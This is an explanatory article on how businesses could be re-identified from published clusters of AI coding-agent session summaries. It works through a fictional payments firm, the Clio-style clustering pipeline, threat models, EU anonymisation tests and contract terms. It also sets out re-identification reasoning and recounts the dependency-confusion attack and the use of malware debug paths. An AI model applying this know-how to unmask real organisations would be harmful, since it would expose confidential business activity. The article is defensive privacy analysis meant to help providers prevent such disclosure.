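# Re-identifying organisations from clustered summaries of AI agent sessions

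## How agent sessions are turned into published clusters

Re-identification means linking anonymised data back to the person or organisation it describes. The familiar cases involve individuals, such as when someone recognises a patient in hospital records that don't include names. Companies face a similar risk now that they give work to AI agents, which are language models with tools for reading files, running commands and calling other software. Model providers and outside researchers want to know what people use agents for, but the raw records contain a lot of private information.

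To protect users' privacy, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, publishes descriptions of groups of sessions. A model summarises each record, software groups similar summaries, and another model writes a short description of each group that contains enough users. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes the method for chat conversations, and by August 2026 Anthropic had renamed the system Anthropic Insights. The protection comes largely from the size of the groups, because a description that fits several hundred users should not identify any one of them. It may still identify their employer if they all work for the same organisation.

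### What a session holds

An agent session, sometimes called a trajectory, is the full record of one run of an agent: the instructions, the files it read and wrote, its commands and tool calls, and their results. A chat log holds mostly what a person chose to type or paste, while a session log also holds everything the agent encountered while working, which nobody vetted beforehand.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) is a public collection of almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who agreed to log their work in more than 700 public repositories (a repository is a project's store of code and its history). The logs contain prompts, replies, file edits, shell commands, code searches and the output of each tool, and in some cases the transcripts of helper agents that the main agent started. More than 45% of the tool calls were shell commands. *Plans They Abandon,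 Reports They Author* (2026), which analyses a smaller release of the same collection, counts 355,942 tool calls compared with 41,622 written replies, and each call includes its tool name, file path and command.

Those developers were already working in public. A private company's logs have the same structure but contain private code. After a satisfaction survey, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, sometimes asks the developer for permission to share a transcript. If the developer agrees, according to Anthropic's *Data usage* page, the software removes known patterns of API keys and access tokens but uploads source code and file contents as they are.

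For Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a classifier tried to infer each user's occupation from clues in the session, such as the project context that the agent loads at the start, the names and structure of the files, and the user's vocabulary. It gave an answer in about 70% of sessions, though some of those answers may have been wrong. An employer is more specific than an occupation, but many of the clues are in the same places.

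### A session at Larkmoor Payments

Larkmoor Payments is a fictional company with 3,000 developers. Its central repository is "lm-ledger-core", and its developers release software with an internal tool, "quayctl", which nobody outside the company has any reason to know. New versions go to a few servers first and then to wider "rings" of them. One afternoon a developer asks the agent to find out why the release is stuck and to get it out before the freeze. The log of the run might contain this:

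| Record | Content |
|---|---|
| Working directory | /home/dev/lm-ledger-core/services/settlement |
| Instructions file | Release with quayctl only. No promotion after 16:30 (settlement freeze). |
| Command | quayctl status --ring 2 |
| Error | QY-417: ledger checksum mismatch, ring 2 on hold |
| File read | recon/checksum_rules.yaml |
| File edit | recon/checksum.go |
| Command | go test ./recon/... |
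| Result | 212 tests passed |
| Command | quayctl promote lm-ledger-core --ring 2 |
| Result | Promotion complete, 16:11 |

The developer didn't name the repository or the tool in the request, but the agent's work added both to the log, along with an error code that exists nowhere else and a rule about half past four.

### From the log to a published description

The pipeline first has a model read the session transcript and answer a fixed set of questions, called facets. In the 2024 version the model was Claude 3 Haiku, and one facet was "What task is the model being asked to perform in this conversation?" The instructions limited open-ended answers to two sentences and forbade personal details and all proper nouns. Other facets have numeric or multiple-choice answers, which the system tallies. A program can compute some of these, such as the number of turns.

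For the Larkmoor session, the answer to the task question might be "to find out why the release of a payment ledger service stopped at the second stage of a rollout, and to fix the checksum mismatch that caused it before a daily settlement freeze". This answer leaves out the company, the repository and quayctl, but still includes the second stage, the checksum and the freeze.

Next, an embedding model (all-mpnet-base-v2, in Clio) converts each answer into a list of 768 numbers, so that answers with similar meanings get similar numbers. An algorithm called k-means then sorts the answers into k clusters. It starts with k centre points, assigns every answer to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats until little changes. Tamkin and colleagues report that k can reach many thousands on large datasets. They keep the exact values secret because organised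 abusers could use them to work out how much traffic they can generate before it forms its own cluster.

The choice of facet determines which sessions count as similar. A question about the task places Larkmoor's stuck releases near those of other companies, while a question about the agent's tools would probably cluster the quayctl sessions much more tightly, even with the name removed, because the answers would all describe the same unusual program. A larger k also makes clusters smaller, so less unrelated material dilutes one company's share.

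Suppose the cluster that receives the Larkmoor session holds 260 sessions from 180 accounts, where the provider counts each login or key as one account. Larkmoor's developers hold 171 of those accounts and ran 248 of the sessions. The system then applies a minimum cluster size, which in Clio means discarding any cluster with too few distinct accounts or too few conversations. If the minimums were 50 accounts and 100 sessions, this cluster would pass.

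The minimum cluster size is loosely based on k-anonymity, which the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney described in 2002. Under k-anonymity, every record in a release should match at least k − 1 others on the attributes that could identify someone, so that anyone searching for one individual finds at least k candidates. With a minimum cluster size, one description similarly covers many accounts. (The k in k-means is unrelated and refers to the number of clusters.) Tamkin and colleagues point out that formal guarantees of this kind are difficult to apply to a system that produces rich text, and they rely instead on several imperfect safeguards applied in sequence.

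A model then writes each cluster's description, which consists of the short name and summary that readers see. Clio gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a random sample of 50 answers from the cluster, plus the 50 answers from other clusters that were closest to the cluster's centre. Claude was prompted to write a two-sentence summary and a name of at most ten words, specific enough to distinguish the cluster from its neighbours.

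That request for contrast matters a lot for a company like Larkmoor. About 48 of the 50 answers from inside the cluster would be Larkmoor's, and most of the 50 from outside would come from other firms with stuck releases. The features that distinguish the cluster would therefore mostly be Larkmoor's own. The name might be "Fix ledger checksum failures blocking staged releases before settlement freeze".

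Before release, another model, the privacy auditor, scores the name and description from 1 to 5. A score of 1 means the text contains names or other easily identifiable information, and a 2 means it contains details that could identify a specific company, website or school. Tamkin and colleagues treat 3 and above as acceptable. The auditor's prompt includes the description but no information about the accounts behind it, so the auditor cannot detect that 171 of the 180 accounts belong to one firm. A description without names would probably score a 4 or a 5. Tamkin and colleagues measured how much private detail got past each of these steps, but only for consumer conversations.

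The last step arranges the remaining clusters, which can number in the thousands, in a tree. The system embeds the cluster names and descriptions and divides them into neighbourhoods of about 40. A model proposes broader categories for each neighbourhood, merges duplicates, assigns every cluster to a parent, and renames each parent to fit the clusters assigned to it. The system repeats these steps until the top level is short enough to browse. Each level is smaller than the one below it by a constant factor, so a three-level tree with 1,000 base clusters and 10 top categories has 100 categories in the middle.

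At the top level, Larkmoor's sessions would fall under a category like "Deploy and operate software", which identifies nobody. A reader who wanted to find the company would look at the base level. In the merging step, however, the model is instructed to consider naming a merged category after a specific technology or tool if many of the clusters concern it. That is harmless for a public tool such as Git, but it would not be for quayctl if the name had passed through the earlier steps.

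### Whose sessions the published studies cover

Anthropic offers Claude on consumer terms (Free, Pro and Max) and commercial terms (Team, Enterprise and the API, which companies use to build Claude into their own software). Larkmoor would be a commercial customer. The published studies differ in which kind of customer they include.

Tamkin and colleagues left out commercial customers because they wanted to study individual use. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) included API traffic, as did the March 2026 edition of Anthropic's Economic Index, which tracks the tasks people bring to Claude. The study of expertise in agentic coding followed in June. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes a spring 2026 pilot in which Anthropic ran studies designed by outside groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit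 that evaluates AI models.

| Study | Sample | Customers |
|---|---|---|
| Clio results, 2024 | 1 million Claude.ai conversations in the main usage analysis | Free and Pro only |
| Agent autonomy, February 2026 | Claude Code sessions, plus 998,481 single tool calls from the public API | Thousands of API customers; "all interactive Claude Code usage" |
| Economic Index, March 2026 | Conversations from Claude.ai and from Anthropic's own API | Includes API customers |
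| Agentic coding, June 2026 | About 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people | Main text and footnotes name no plans |
| Outside-researcher pilot, 2026 | About 250,000 conversations for each of three groups | Free, Pro and Max only |

The February study comes closest to a published clustering of business agents. Anthropic had no reliable way to link separate API requests into sessions, so it clustered individual tool calls, which a model had rated with the surrounding instructions and conversation in view. It then dropped clusters with too few tool calls or too few customers. Some of the names that survived are narrow. One reads "Relocate metallic sodium and reactive chemical containers in laboratory settings", and it is hard to imagine a very large number of companies behind that. (Anthropic suspects that many of its riskiest clusters are tests and not real work, so there may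 be no laboratory at all.)

For the June study, Anthropic included sessions from the command line, Claude.ai and the desktop app. According to the footnotes, it excluded third-party code editors, software development kits and runs without a user present, and it sees only aggregates over a minimum number of distinct users. It is unclear from the text and footnotes whether the 235,000 people included developers on Team or Enterprise plans. It would be best to ask Anthropic before citing the study as a precedent for releasing clusters of business sessions.

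For the pilot, Anthropic used no Team, Enterprise or API data, and its Claude Code sample came from consumers who had opted in to having their data used to improve models. Staff also read every cluster description before passing it on. Consumer sessions can still contain company code, because a Larkmoor developer can open lm-ledger-core with a personal Pro account, but a handful of such developers would rarely be enough to form a cluster.

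As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a measurement of how often a reader can trace clusters of business agent sessions to the organisation behind them. The Larkmoor figures illustrate how this can happen but don't measure how common it is.

### Why business traffic changes the problem

A group of k hides its members when they have little in common beyond what the description mentions. Consumers who ask for help with a broken dishwasher are strangers to each other, so a reader who learns that 180 of them did so learns nothing about any one of them. Larkmoor's developers share a repository, a release tool, a set of error codes and a daily freeze, which make their summaries similar. Because the pipeline clusters summaries by similarity, it tends to group these colleagues together, and there are enough of them to meet the minimum. A reader who knows the company's procedures can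 then recognise it, even though each developer is well hidden among the other 170.

After auditors from Imperial College London linked one cluster in the pilot to a popular open-source project, Anthropic judged it very unlikely that a private or internal tool could surface in the same way, because many unrelated users would have to be using the tool and because the studies contained no Team, Enterprise or API data. Both reasons are reasonable for consumer traffic. If the sample includes business traffic, the second no longer applies and the first is much weaker, because a minimum number of users does not require the users to be unrelated. On a help page about Clio, Anthropic promises that each insight it shares will represent "a meaningful diversity of users and inputs". Larkmoor's 171 accounts are a diversity of users in the plain sense, even though they all belong to one customer.

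The minimum also counts different things for different types of customer. If every Larkmoor developer has a separate login, the company contributes 171 accounts to the cluster. If Larkmoor runs a single agent product on one API key, the provider may see only one account, however many people use the product. The February study counted API customers, so Larkmoor would presumably have counted once. Its cluster had at most nine other customers, so it might never have been published.

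## Deciding what must stay hidden and from whom

Before preparing a release, a provider has to decide what would count as a failure. A reader could learn three things from the Larkmoor cluster's name, "Fix ledger checksum failures blocking staged releases before settlement freeze". They could work out that the sessions involve the tool quayctl. They could work out that the sessions are Larkmoor's. If they recognise Larkmoor, they could also learn something it hasn't made public, such as that its payment releases keep getting stuck shortly before the daily freeze.

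Anyone can recognise Git in a cluster's description without learning whose sessions the cluster contains. A reader might also recognise a company from a cluster about its public help pages and learn nothing new about its work. Organisational disclosure, which means linking an identifiable organisation to something it has not made public, matters most.

Recognising a company in a cluster can be a disclosure in itself, because it shows that the company uses the provider's models. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, Anthropic may publicly name a business customer unless the customer opts out. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's Services Agreement forbids either side from announcing the relationship without written permission. If a company has opted out or has signed OpenAI's agreement, a cluster that points to it reveals a relationship the provider had agreed not to announce.

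### Anthropic's threat model

A threat model sets out the harms a system should prevent and who might try to cause them. Anthropic published one in August 2026 alongside the data from its pilot with outside researchers, which it hopes to expand, according to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026). It covers four harms:

| Harm | What someone learns | Anthropic's example |
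|---|---|---|
| Identity linkage | That a particular person used Claude, or what they discussed with it | A named person discussed their bankruptcy |
| Attribute disclosure | A sensitive, non-public fact about an identifiable person | Someone has a serious medical condition |
| Small-group disclosure | A fact about the members of a small, identifiable group | Something sensitive about one local congregation |
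| Organisational disclosure | A non-public activity of an identifiable organisation | A company's unannounced product plans |

Anthropic describes organisational disclosure as a matter of commercial confidentiality, not personal privacy, but still treats it as in scope. Larkmoor's stuck releases are less dramatic than a secret product, but they are also non-public.

An attack can succeed without narrowing a cluster to one candidate. In Anthropic's example, linking a cluster to a group of twenty real people matters little if the cluster is about swimming, but much more if it is about ending a relationship. Similarly, a shortlist of five payment firms wouldn't do much harm if the cluster concerned stuck releases, but it could if the cluster concerned an unannounced security breach.

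The adversary is a "motivated intruder", a concept from the UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) that describes a competent person who wants to identify someone and will use any public resource to do it. Anthropic assumes the intruder knows the whole method, including the study's questions, the products it sampled and the length of the sampling window. The intruder can search the web, news archives, social media, public records and other published datasets, and has the most capable AI models available. They work from outside Anthropic and see only the study data it publishes. The auditors who tested the pilot data against this kind of adversary got $1,000 in Claude credits, with an offer of more. Anthropic also considered people who plant conversations in the sample, but judged this impractical.

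Anthropic doesn't count it as a harm when readers learn general facts about anonymous users, even unflattering ones. It also accepts that readers can sometimes work out a number it has withheld. For example, if a cluster of 100 conversations is 70% "low" frustration and 29% "medium", the remaining conversation must be "high". Anthropic treats this as a problem only if it leads to one of the four harms. Such harm is more likely with business customers, because the withheld remainder in a breakdown by industry might be a single firm.

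One of the model's assumptions holds much better for people than for companies. Anthropic argues that combining several studies is not an effective way to identify anyone, because each study draws its own random sample from its own time window. An individual will rarely appear in more than one sample, but a company with 3,000 developers would probably appear in every study that included business traffic. A reader who recognised the company in one study could then look for it in the others.

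### When only one company uses the tool

Under the threat model, identifying a tool is not a harm in itself. Anthropic applied this rule when the auditors linked a cluster to a popular open-source project, because the link revealed nothing about an identifiable person, small group or organisation.

This makes sense for a tool with many unrelated users, because a reader who identifies the tool still has thousands of candidates. But only Larkmoor uses quayctl, so a reader who knows this and identifies the tool has also identified the company, and can learn from the rest of the description what Larkmoor was doing with it. The rule therefore shouldn't cover private tools. Anthropic's wording supports this, because it describes a case where "many unrelated users" share the tool.

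A stranger has no reason to connect quayctl with Larkmoor unless the connection is public, for instance in a job advert. Otherwise, only people who have dealt with the company would make the link.

Some cases fall in between. Four banks might use the same specialist settlement package, or one company might maintain an open-source project that hardly anyone else runs. Most of the project's sessions could then come from that company, even though the code is public. It would be better to estimate how many organisations could plausibly be behind the sessions than to count the tool's users. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum number of users substantially, so that only extremely popular tools could surface, but a large enough company could meet a higher minimum by itself.

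### What different readers already know

How much a description reveals depends on the reader's side information, meaning what they already know or can look up. The following comparison is an illustration, not a test result:

| Reader | Side information | What they might get from the Larkmoor cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Stranger | Public sources, with an AI model to search them | That some payment company has trouble with releases |
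| Competitor | The same sources, plus knowledge of the industry | A shortlist of firms with a daily settlement freeze and staged releases |
| Supplier | Larkmoor's schedules, error messages and support requests | That the company is Larkmoor, and that the problem is common |
| Former employee | Internal names and procedures | That the company is Larkmoor, and that it still hasn't fixed the problem |

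The readers who can recognise Larkmoor most easily often have the least to learn. A former employee already knows about the checksums and the freeze. They would learn that the failures continue, that the developers now hand them to Claude and, if the release includes the size of the cluster, roughly how common they are. A supplier negotiating a new contract, or a competitor that has just hired the former employee, could probably make more use of this information.

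The threat model limits side information to what a member of the public could reasonably obtain. As written, it doesn't cover a supplier's support requests or a former employee's memories.

The ICO's own version of the motivated intruder is broader. In ICO's *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?*, the intruder can question people who know more, or advertise for them to come forward. The examples of intruders include industrial spies, and the ICO tells organisations to consider an intruder's background knowledge and their relationship to the person in the data. In one example, an employee works out that an absence statistic refers to a colleague, because they know who is on long-term sick leave. (The guidance concerns people, not companies, and has been under review since the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act became law in June 2025.)

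Almost any description is recognisable to someone who knows enough, and a provider can't test a release against other people's memories, so it has good reason to limit the background knowledge it guards against. The ICO advises starting with recorded information and established facts, which are easier to check. It also wants a reasonable basis for thinking that personal knowledge creates a significant rather than hypothetical risk, and it doesn't treat a lucky guess as a disclosure.

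For consumers, ignoring private knowledge when deciding what to hide adds fairly little risk. Only a few friends and relatives know enough to recognise any one user, and they would also have to come across the right cluster. Larkmoor's 3,000 developers all have private knowledge of the company, as do everyone who has left and every firm that connects to its systems. With that many people, it is reasonable to expect that one of them will read a public dataset about coding agents.

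The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection regulators, addresses the same issue in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). In one example, a research institute with a table of patient data can ignore people who know the patients, because the table isn't public and a leak would be very unlikely to reach those people. Anthropic put the pilot's clusters on a public website, so it couldn't use this argument for a similar release of business data.

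A confidentiality agreement with the former employee or the supplier would help only a little. The EDPB doesn't treat a contractual ban as equivalent to a legal one, because the parties can change the contract or ignore it. It also warns against assuming that nobody is motivated to identify the data, since identification can happen by accident. A former Larkmoor developer who browses the clusters out of curiosity might recognise the settlement freeze.

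A provider that releases business clusters should include informed insiders in its threat model. It probably can't stop them from recognising their own company, but it can ask whether they would learn anything sensitive from the description.

### What data protection law covers

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects people, not companies. It doesn't apply to anonymous data, and the EDPB's draft gives three tests for whether data is anonymous. Anthropic uses the same tests to assess its releases.

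- **No Record Isolation:** nobody in the data can be told apart from everyone else by a particular mix of characteristics. On a busy street, many people may be wearing black suits and many may be walking dogs, but if only one person is doing both, the combination identifies them.
- **No Linkage:** nobody can match the data to information about the same person held elsewhere.
- **No Inference:** nobody can draw a conclusion from the data that is both specific and meaningful. It is specific if it concerns one identifiable person. It is meaningful if it could affect that person's rights and interests and depends on the data, not on general knowledge. From "Green is a popular colour", a reader might guess that Connor likes green, but the guess comes from a fact about the whole population, so it doesn't count.

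Data that passes all three tests is anonymous. If it fails one, it may still be anonymous, so the provider has to investigate further. For data to be anonymous, the chance of identifying someone must be insignificant, but not necessarily zero. That chance can differ between readers, so the same data can be anonymous to a stranger and personal data to someone with additional information that helps identify people.

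The Larkmoor cluster would probably pass, because none of the 171 developers stands out. But information about a company can sometimes count as information about a person. In one of the EDPB's examples, a taxi firm collects location data to plan its routes, but the data also shows when drivers take their breaks. If a single manager were responsible for all of Larkmoor's releases, a cluster about repeated failures might affect how the company treats that manager. The link would count only if there were a concrete possibility of this.

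A provider could run the three tests on organisations by replacing "person" with "organisation", though the law doesn't require it. For the inference test, the EDPB suggests producing the data with and without a person's records and checking whether the same conclusion is still possible. Removing any one developer's records would leave the Larkmoor cluster almost unchanged, but removing all of Larkmoor's would leave 12 sessions from 9 accounts, well below the minimums of 100 sessions and 50 accounts, and the cluster would disappear. Anything a reader learned about Larkmoor from the cluster must therefore have come from Larkmoor's own sessions.

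The tests may still change. The EDPB adopted the draft on 7 July 2026 to update European guidance from 2014, and accepted public comments until 30 October. Anyone relying on the tests should check for a final version.

### What companies can rely on instead

In the EU and the US, trade secret law protects information that is valuable because it is secret, as long as its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Some of Larkmoor's settlement procedures might qualify, but a ten-word cluster name may not reveal enough of them to support a claim, even if a competitor could recognise the company from it.

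Official statistics have stricter rules. EU statistical offices must protect businesses as well as people, so they normally can't publish a total that would let readers work out one firm's figures. These rules don't bind AI providers, but they are a useful precedent for protecting companies.

Larkmoor's most direct protection is its contract with the provider. Under Anthropic's commercial terms, as of November 2026, everything a customer submits and receives is the customer's confidential information. Anthropic may use it only to exercise its rights and perform its obligations under the terms, and may share it only with employees, agents and advisers who need to know it. The sections on customer content, data privacy and confidentiality make no exception for aggregated data. The terms also incorporate a separate data processing addendum, so a customer should check that too.

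It is unclear whether a cluster description still counts as Larkmoor's confidential information. A provider could argue that it contains none of Larkmoor's text and describes only a general pattern. Larkmoor could reply that nearly all of the pattern came from its own sessions. The easier it is to recognise Larkmoor in the description, the weaker the provider's argument.

Anthropic makes a more specific promise in its help page *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*. It says that its safeguards protect "customer confidentiality" and ensure that results don't reveal information about "individuals or small groups of customers", though it may share aggregated insights with the public. Publishing the Larkmoor cluster would be hard to reconcile with this promise. Although the cluster has 180 accounts, it contains at most ten customers, one of which supplied 95% of the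 sessions. However, a help page may carry less weight than a contract.

Under the May 2025 version of its agreement, OpenAI may use business content only as necessary to provide the service, comply with the law, enforce its policies and prevent abuse. The list doesn't include publishing research about usage. To release clusters of business sessions, OpenAI would presumably need either the customers' consent or a convincing argument that the clusters are no longer customer content. Customers should check whether a newer version applies to them.

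Even a clear breach might not bring much compensation. Both companies generally limit their liability to what the customer paid over the previous twelve months. Anthropic also excludes lost profits, while OpenAI's 2025 agreement allows claims for them after a breach of confidentiality, up to the same limit. If Larkmoor lost a major client because of a disclosure, the damage could far exceed that limit.

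In the pilot, Anthropic could review the outside researchers' work on four grounds: user privacy, information that could help people violate its usage policies, its own confidential information, and accuracy. Customers' confidential information wasn't a separate ground, which was reasonable in a study without business accounts. If Anthropic extends the programme to business data, it should add that ground.

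## Finding the names and file paths that point to one organisation

The most direct clues to an organisation are names its own staff invented, such as the names of repositories, release tools or unannounced products. An agent's log records these names when the agent opens files or runs commands that contain them. The names may not reach a cluster description, but anyone preparing a data release has to know which ones to look for.

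### Where the names appear

The examples below come from Larkmoor, and several are new.

| Identifier | Where it appears in a session | Example | How an outsider could link it to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repository or package name | Working directory, import lines, install commands | lm-ledger-core | A published app or web page lists it as a component |
| Internal hostname | Commands, configuration files, error messages | ledger-db.larkmoor.internal | It contains the company's name |
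| Ticket prefix | Requests, branch names, commit messages | SETL-2291 | The company's open-source projects use the same prefix |
| Project codename | Requests, planning documents, folder names | Lantern | A news report or a former employee mentions it |
| User name | Home directory at the start of a file path | /home/mkessler | A public coding profile has the same user name and gives an employer |
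| Cloud resource name | Deployment commands, configuration files | lm-settle-prod-eu | A public link or error page exposes it |
| Custom tool or server name | Shell commands, tool calls | quayctl | A job advert asks for experience with it |
| Instruction file | Text the agent loads at the start | "Release with quayctl only" | Someone has copied the file into a public repository |

Instruction files spread names widely. *The New .env*, by the security company Radware, explains that coding agents read a project's instruction file (such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md) at the start of every session. Larkmoor's rule about releases therefore puts "quayctl" into the logs of sessions unrelated to releases.

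A user name is a less direct clue, because the reader has to match it to a person and then find out where that person works. Public data can help with the matching. *A Global Author-Identity Map for the World of Code* (2026) groups 106.8 million author names from public commits into 62.7 million developer identities. This map would not help with the session in the earlier example, because its user name was the generic "dev".

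### Names that have identified organisations before

In 2021 the security researcher Alex Birsan showed that an outsider can exploit the names of a company's internal packages. A package is a reusable piece of code, and companies often combine private packages with public ones from registries such as npm. According to Naked Security's *How one man silently infiltrated dozens of high-tech networks* (2021), Birsan noticed that code published by Apple, Microsoft, Tesla and others listed the internal packages it depended on. He reasoned that these names would be unique worldwide because nobody else would have a reason to choose them.

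Birsan then published packages under the same names, with higher version numbers. Many companies' systems installed them as if they were updates, and a harmless script inside each package reported back to him. This technique, called dependency confusion, worked on 35 companies and earned him $130,000 in rewards, according to Malwarebytes' *Researcher's audacious hack demonstrates new type of supply-chain attack* (2021).

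Birsan already knew who had published the code he started from, so he didn't have to work out whose package a name belonged to. But anyone with a list like his can look up an unfamiliar package name from a session and find the company listed next to it.

Such lists are still easy to compile. *Supply Chain Insecurity* (2026) examined 9,212 iPhone apps, which can contain readable names and versions of software libraries, and demonstrated dependency confusion against apps from nine well-known companies. Some names identify the organisation without a list. *Open Source, Open Threats?* (2025) describes an attack package called "@swiggy-private/analytics", which imitated an internal package at Swiggy, a food delivery company.

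File paths have a longer history as evidence, mostly in investigations of malware. When a developer compiles a Windows program, the compiler can store the full path of a debugging file inside it. Miller (2019), in *Definitive Dossier of Devilish Debug Details*, gives a made-up example:

D:\smiller\projects\super_evil_stuff\shellcode\Test\obj\Debug\Test.pdb

The debug path in a compiled program contains the developer's user name and the names of the project folders, much like the working directory in an agent session. Stevens (2017) reports using such paths to track malware makers in *PE files and debug info*. In the second part of *Definitive Dossier of Devilish Debug Details*, Berninger (2019) writes that his team at the security company Mandiant sometimes used them to connect malware with particular groups.

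Most words in a file path are too common to point to one organisation. Miller surveyed more than 10 million malware samples and found that unrelated groups used the same folder names, including "backdoor" and "dropper". Words like "Users" and "Desktop" were even less useful for telling groups apart. The security blog Hexacorn recalls in *PDBs… from the the good sauce…* that the most common user name in another collection of malware was "Administrator".

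A company's name in a path can also point to the wrong company. One piece of malware in Miller's survey came from a project that its makers named "AsusShellCode" so it would pass for software from Asus. A folder called "stripe" in an agent session probably belongs to one of the many businesses that take payments through Stripe, not to Stripe itself.

Malware authors have good reason to remove or fake their paths, and Miller found many samples with the paths blanked out. Larkmoor's developers have no such reason, so the paths in their sessions are likely to be genuine.

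### What shared agent logs contain

Researchers can now study these strings in large public collections. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) found 14,789 exported sessions in 1,441 public repositories by searching GitHub. *AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) collected 635,886 sessions that GitHub displays on the pages of public repositories, without needing developers to opt in. File operations (39.9%) and shell commands (37.4%), the kinds of tool call most likely to contain paths and tool names, made up more than three quarters of the tool calls.

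Developers also publish their own logs. Hugging Face's *Agent Traces on the Hub* (2026) invites users of its data-sharing site to upload session files straight from their computers without preprocessing, but the company's *Hub documentation* advises them to review and redact the files before making them public.

Studies of what leaks into such logs have focused on credentials (passwords and access keys). *Soei* (2026) examined 45 sessions from one developer and found strings that looked like credentials in 16 of them. Only 44 of the 1,326 affected records were the developer's own prompts, and the other 97% were the agent's messages and tool inputs. Many were repeats, since the 208 matches most likely to be real contained only five different keys. One developer can't represent everyone, but an agent would plausibly repeat the name of a repository or tool at least as often as a password.

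Leaked settings files can link a name to a company. Claude Code saves every command a developer permanently approves, word for word, in a settings file in the project folder. *Your AI coding assistant just shipped your API keys* reports that the security company Lakera checked about 46,500 npm packages and found that 428 included this file by accident. Of those files, 33 contained credentials. If Larkmoor published a package with an approved "quayctl promote" command in its settings file, a stranger could connect the tool with the company.

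Anthropic had a similar accident when it published a version of Claude Code with files that link the finished program to its original source code. According to *VibeGuard* (2026), these files contained the addresses of internal databases.

No published study appears to have counted internal names in agent logs the way these studies count credentials. The AgentLogs collection might be a good place to start, because it records which repository each session belongs to. But names in public repositories are already public, so the results might not apply to private code.

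### Measuring how telling a string is

A provider can estimate how far a string narrows the search by counting the organisations whose sessions contain it. If the data covers N organisations and the string occurs in m of them, then

bits = log₂(N / m)

Each bit halves the number of candidates. A string that occurs in 1 of 4,096 organisations carries 12 bits, because halving 4,096 twelve times leaves one.

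Suppose a provider's sample covers 768,000 users at 4,096 organisations, including all 3,000 of Larkmoor's developers. The counts below are invented. For comparison, they also cover kubectl, a widely used public tool for managing servers, and a public tool with few users.

| String | Users | Bits, counting users | Organisations | Bits, counting organisations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| src/utils | 384,000 | 1 | 2,048 | 1 |
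| kubectl | 96,000 | 3 | 1,024 | 2 |
| Small public tool | 375 | 11 | 256 | 4 |
| lm-ledger-core | 1,500 | 9 | 1 | 12 |
| quayctl | 3,000 | 8 | 1 | 12 |

Ranking the strings by how few people use them misjudges the risk. It puts the small public tool first, with only 375 users, even though they work at 256 different organisations. Eight times as many people use quayctl, but they all work at Larkmoor, so the name points to that one company however many developers it hires.

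The same mistake is possible with debug paths. Hexacorn lists one path that occurs in 21,504 files, but its folder names look like they come from a single software vendor's build system. If so, the path points to one organisation despite appearing in so many files.

Shortening a name doesn't necessarily make it safe. Removing the "lm-" from Larkmoor's "lm-ledger-core" repository leaves "ledger-core". If eight organisations have something with that name, it still provides 9 bits of identifying information and narrows the candidates to those eight.

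Bits from different strings add up only if the strings occur independently. Two words that each occur in 64 of the 4,096 organisations carry 6 bits each, so together they could single out one organisation. But if both are common in the payments industry, they will often occur together and leave many more candidates. Since quayctl already narrows the search to one organisation, adding lm-ledger-core cannot narrow it further.

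A provider should keep some other limits in mind when using these counts:

- **Contractors can make a private name look shared.** If a consultancy's staff use quayctl while working for Larkmoor, a count based on billing records will show two organisations and 11 bits. The count should follow the organisation the work is for, where the provider can tell.
- **A small sample makes ordinary names look unique.** A tool that twenty companies use may turn up in only one company's sampled sessions.
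- **A unique string may lead nowhere.** A randomly generated job number also carries 12 bits, but it won't help a reader who can't find it anywhere else.

The provider should check whether a rare string also appears in public, preferably near a company's name. Searching downloaded copies of public code and package lists is best, because typing a customer's internal names into an outside search engine would disclose them to whoever runs it. If the search finds nothing, only informed insiders are likely to recognise the string.

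### Why redaction tools miss internal names

Redaction software mostly looks for strings with a recognisable shape, such as email addresses, which contain an @ sign, and access keys, many of which begin with a fixed prefix. The redaction patterns in *PROJECTMEM* (2026), a memory system for coding agents, rely on such prefixes and deliberately leave ordinary text about debugging unchanged. This keeps the log usable but also leaves internal names in it.

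Pattern matching cannot distinguish the private command quayctl from the public command kubectl, because both are short, lower-case and end in "ctl".

Baumann and colleagues cleaned the prompts and replies in their public collection with two tools, one for personal details such as names and email addresses and one for credentials. They describe no step for removing internal project or tool names, which they had little need to do because the repositories were public. The same two tools would probably leave the Larkmoor log unchanged. A rule for home directories might catch "/home/dev", but not the "lm-ledger-core" after it.

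A scan that finds no identifying patterns is weak evidence that a dataset is anonymous. *CatchBench* (2026), a test set for catching agent failures, reports no matches in its records for seven patterns, including email addresses and home directories. Those records deliberately include each item's source repository and file path so that others can check them. This is fine for public sources, but the scan would also find no matches if the repositories were private.

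*CIDR* (Savenkov, 2026) describes what may be the most thorough attempt to hide companies' identities, in a collection of 4,687 private repositories that businesses agreed to license. Savenkov used five detectors, for credentials, personal details, internal network addresses, names of people and organisations, and codenames and client names from a dictionary that the businesses supplied. DataClaw, a tool for publishing one's own agent sessions, similarly tells the agent to ask its user for company names and internal addresses that pattern matching might miss.

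Even with the dictionary, Savenkov's software searches only the comments and quoted text in code files. It leaves the names of functions and variables intact so that the code keeps its structure, so a function called "quayctl_promote" would keep its name. Savenkov acknowledges that an informed reader might still recognise a company from its naming habits. The licence forbids attempts to identify companies this way.

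An AI provider with thousands of customers can't easily ask each of them for a dictionary, but it could build one from the counts in the previous section by listing every name that recurs in one organisation's sessions and nobody else's. The list would include quayctl and lm-ledger-core without anyone at Larkmoor having to report them. It would be highly confidential, so the provider would need to restrict access to it.

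Codenames that are ordinary words would still get through. "Lantern" might occur in the sessions of 512 organisations, which gives it only 3 bits, even though Larkmoor alone uses it for an unannounced product. Counting each organisation's uses of the word would help. If Larkmoor accounted for 90% of them, someone should check what the word means in Larkmoor's sessions.

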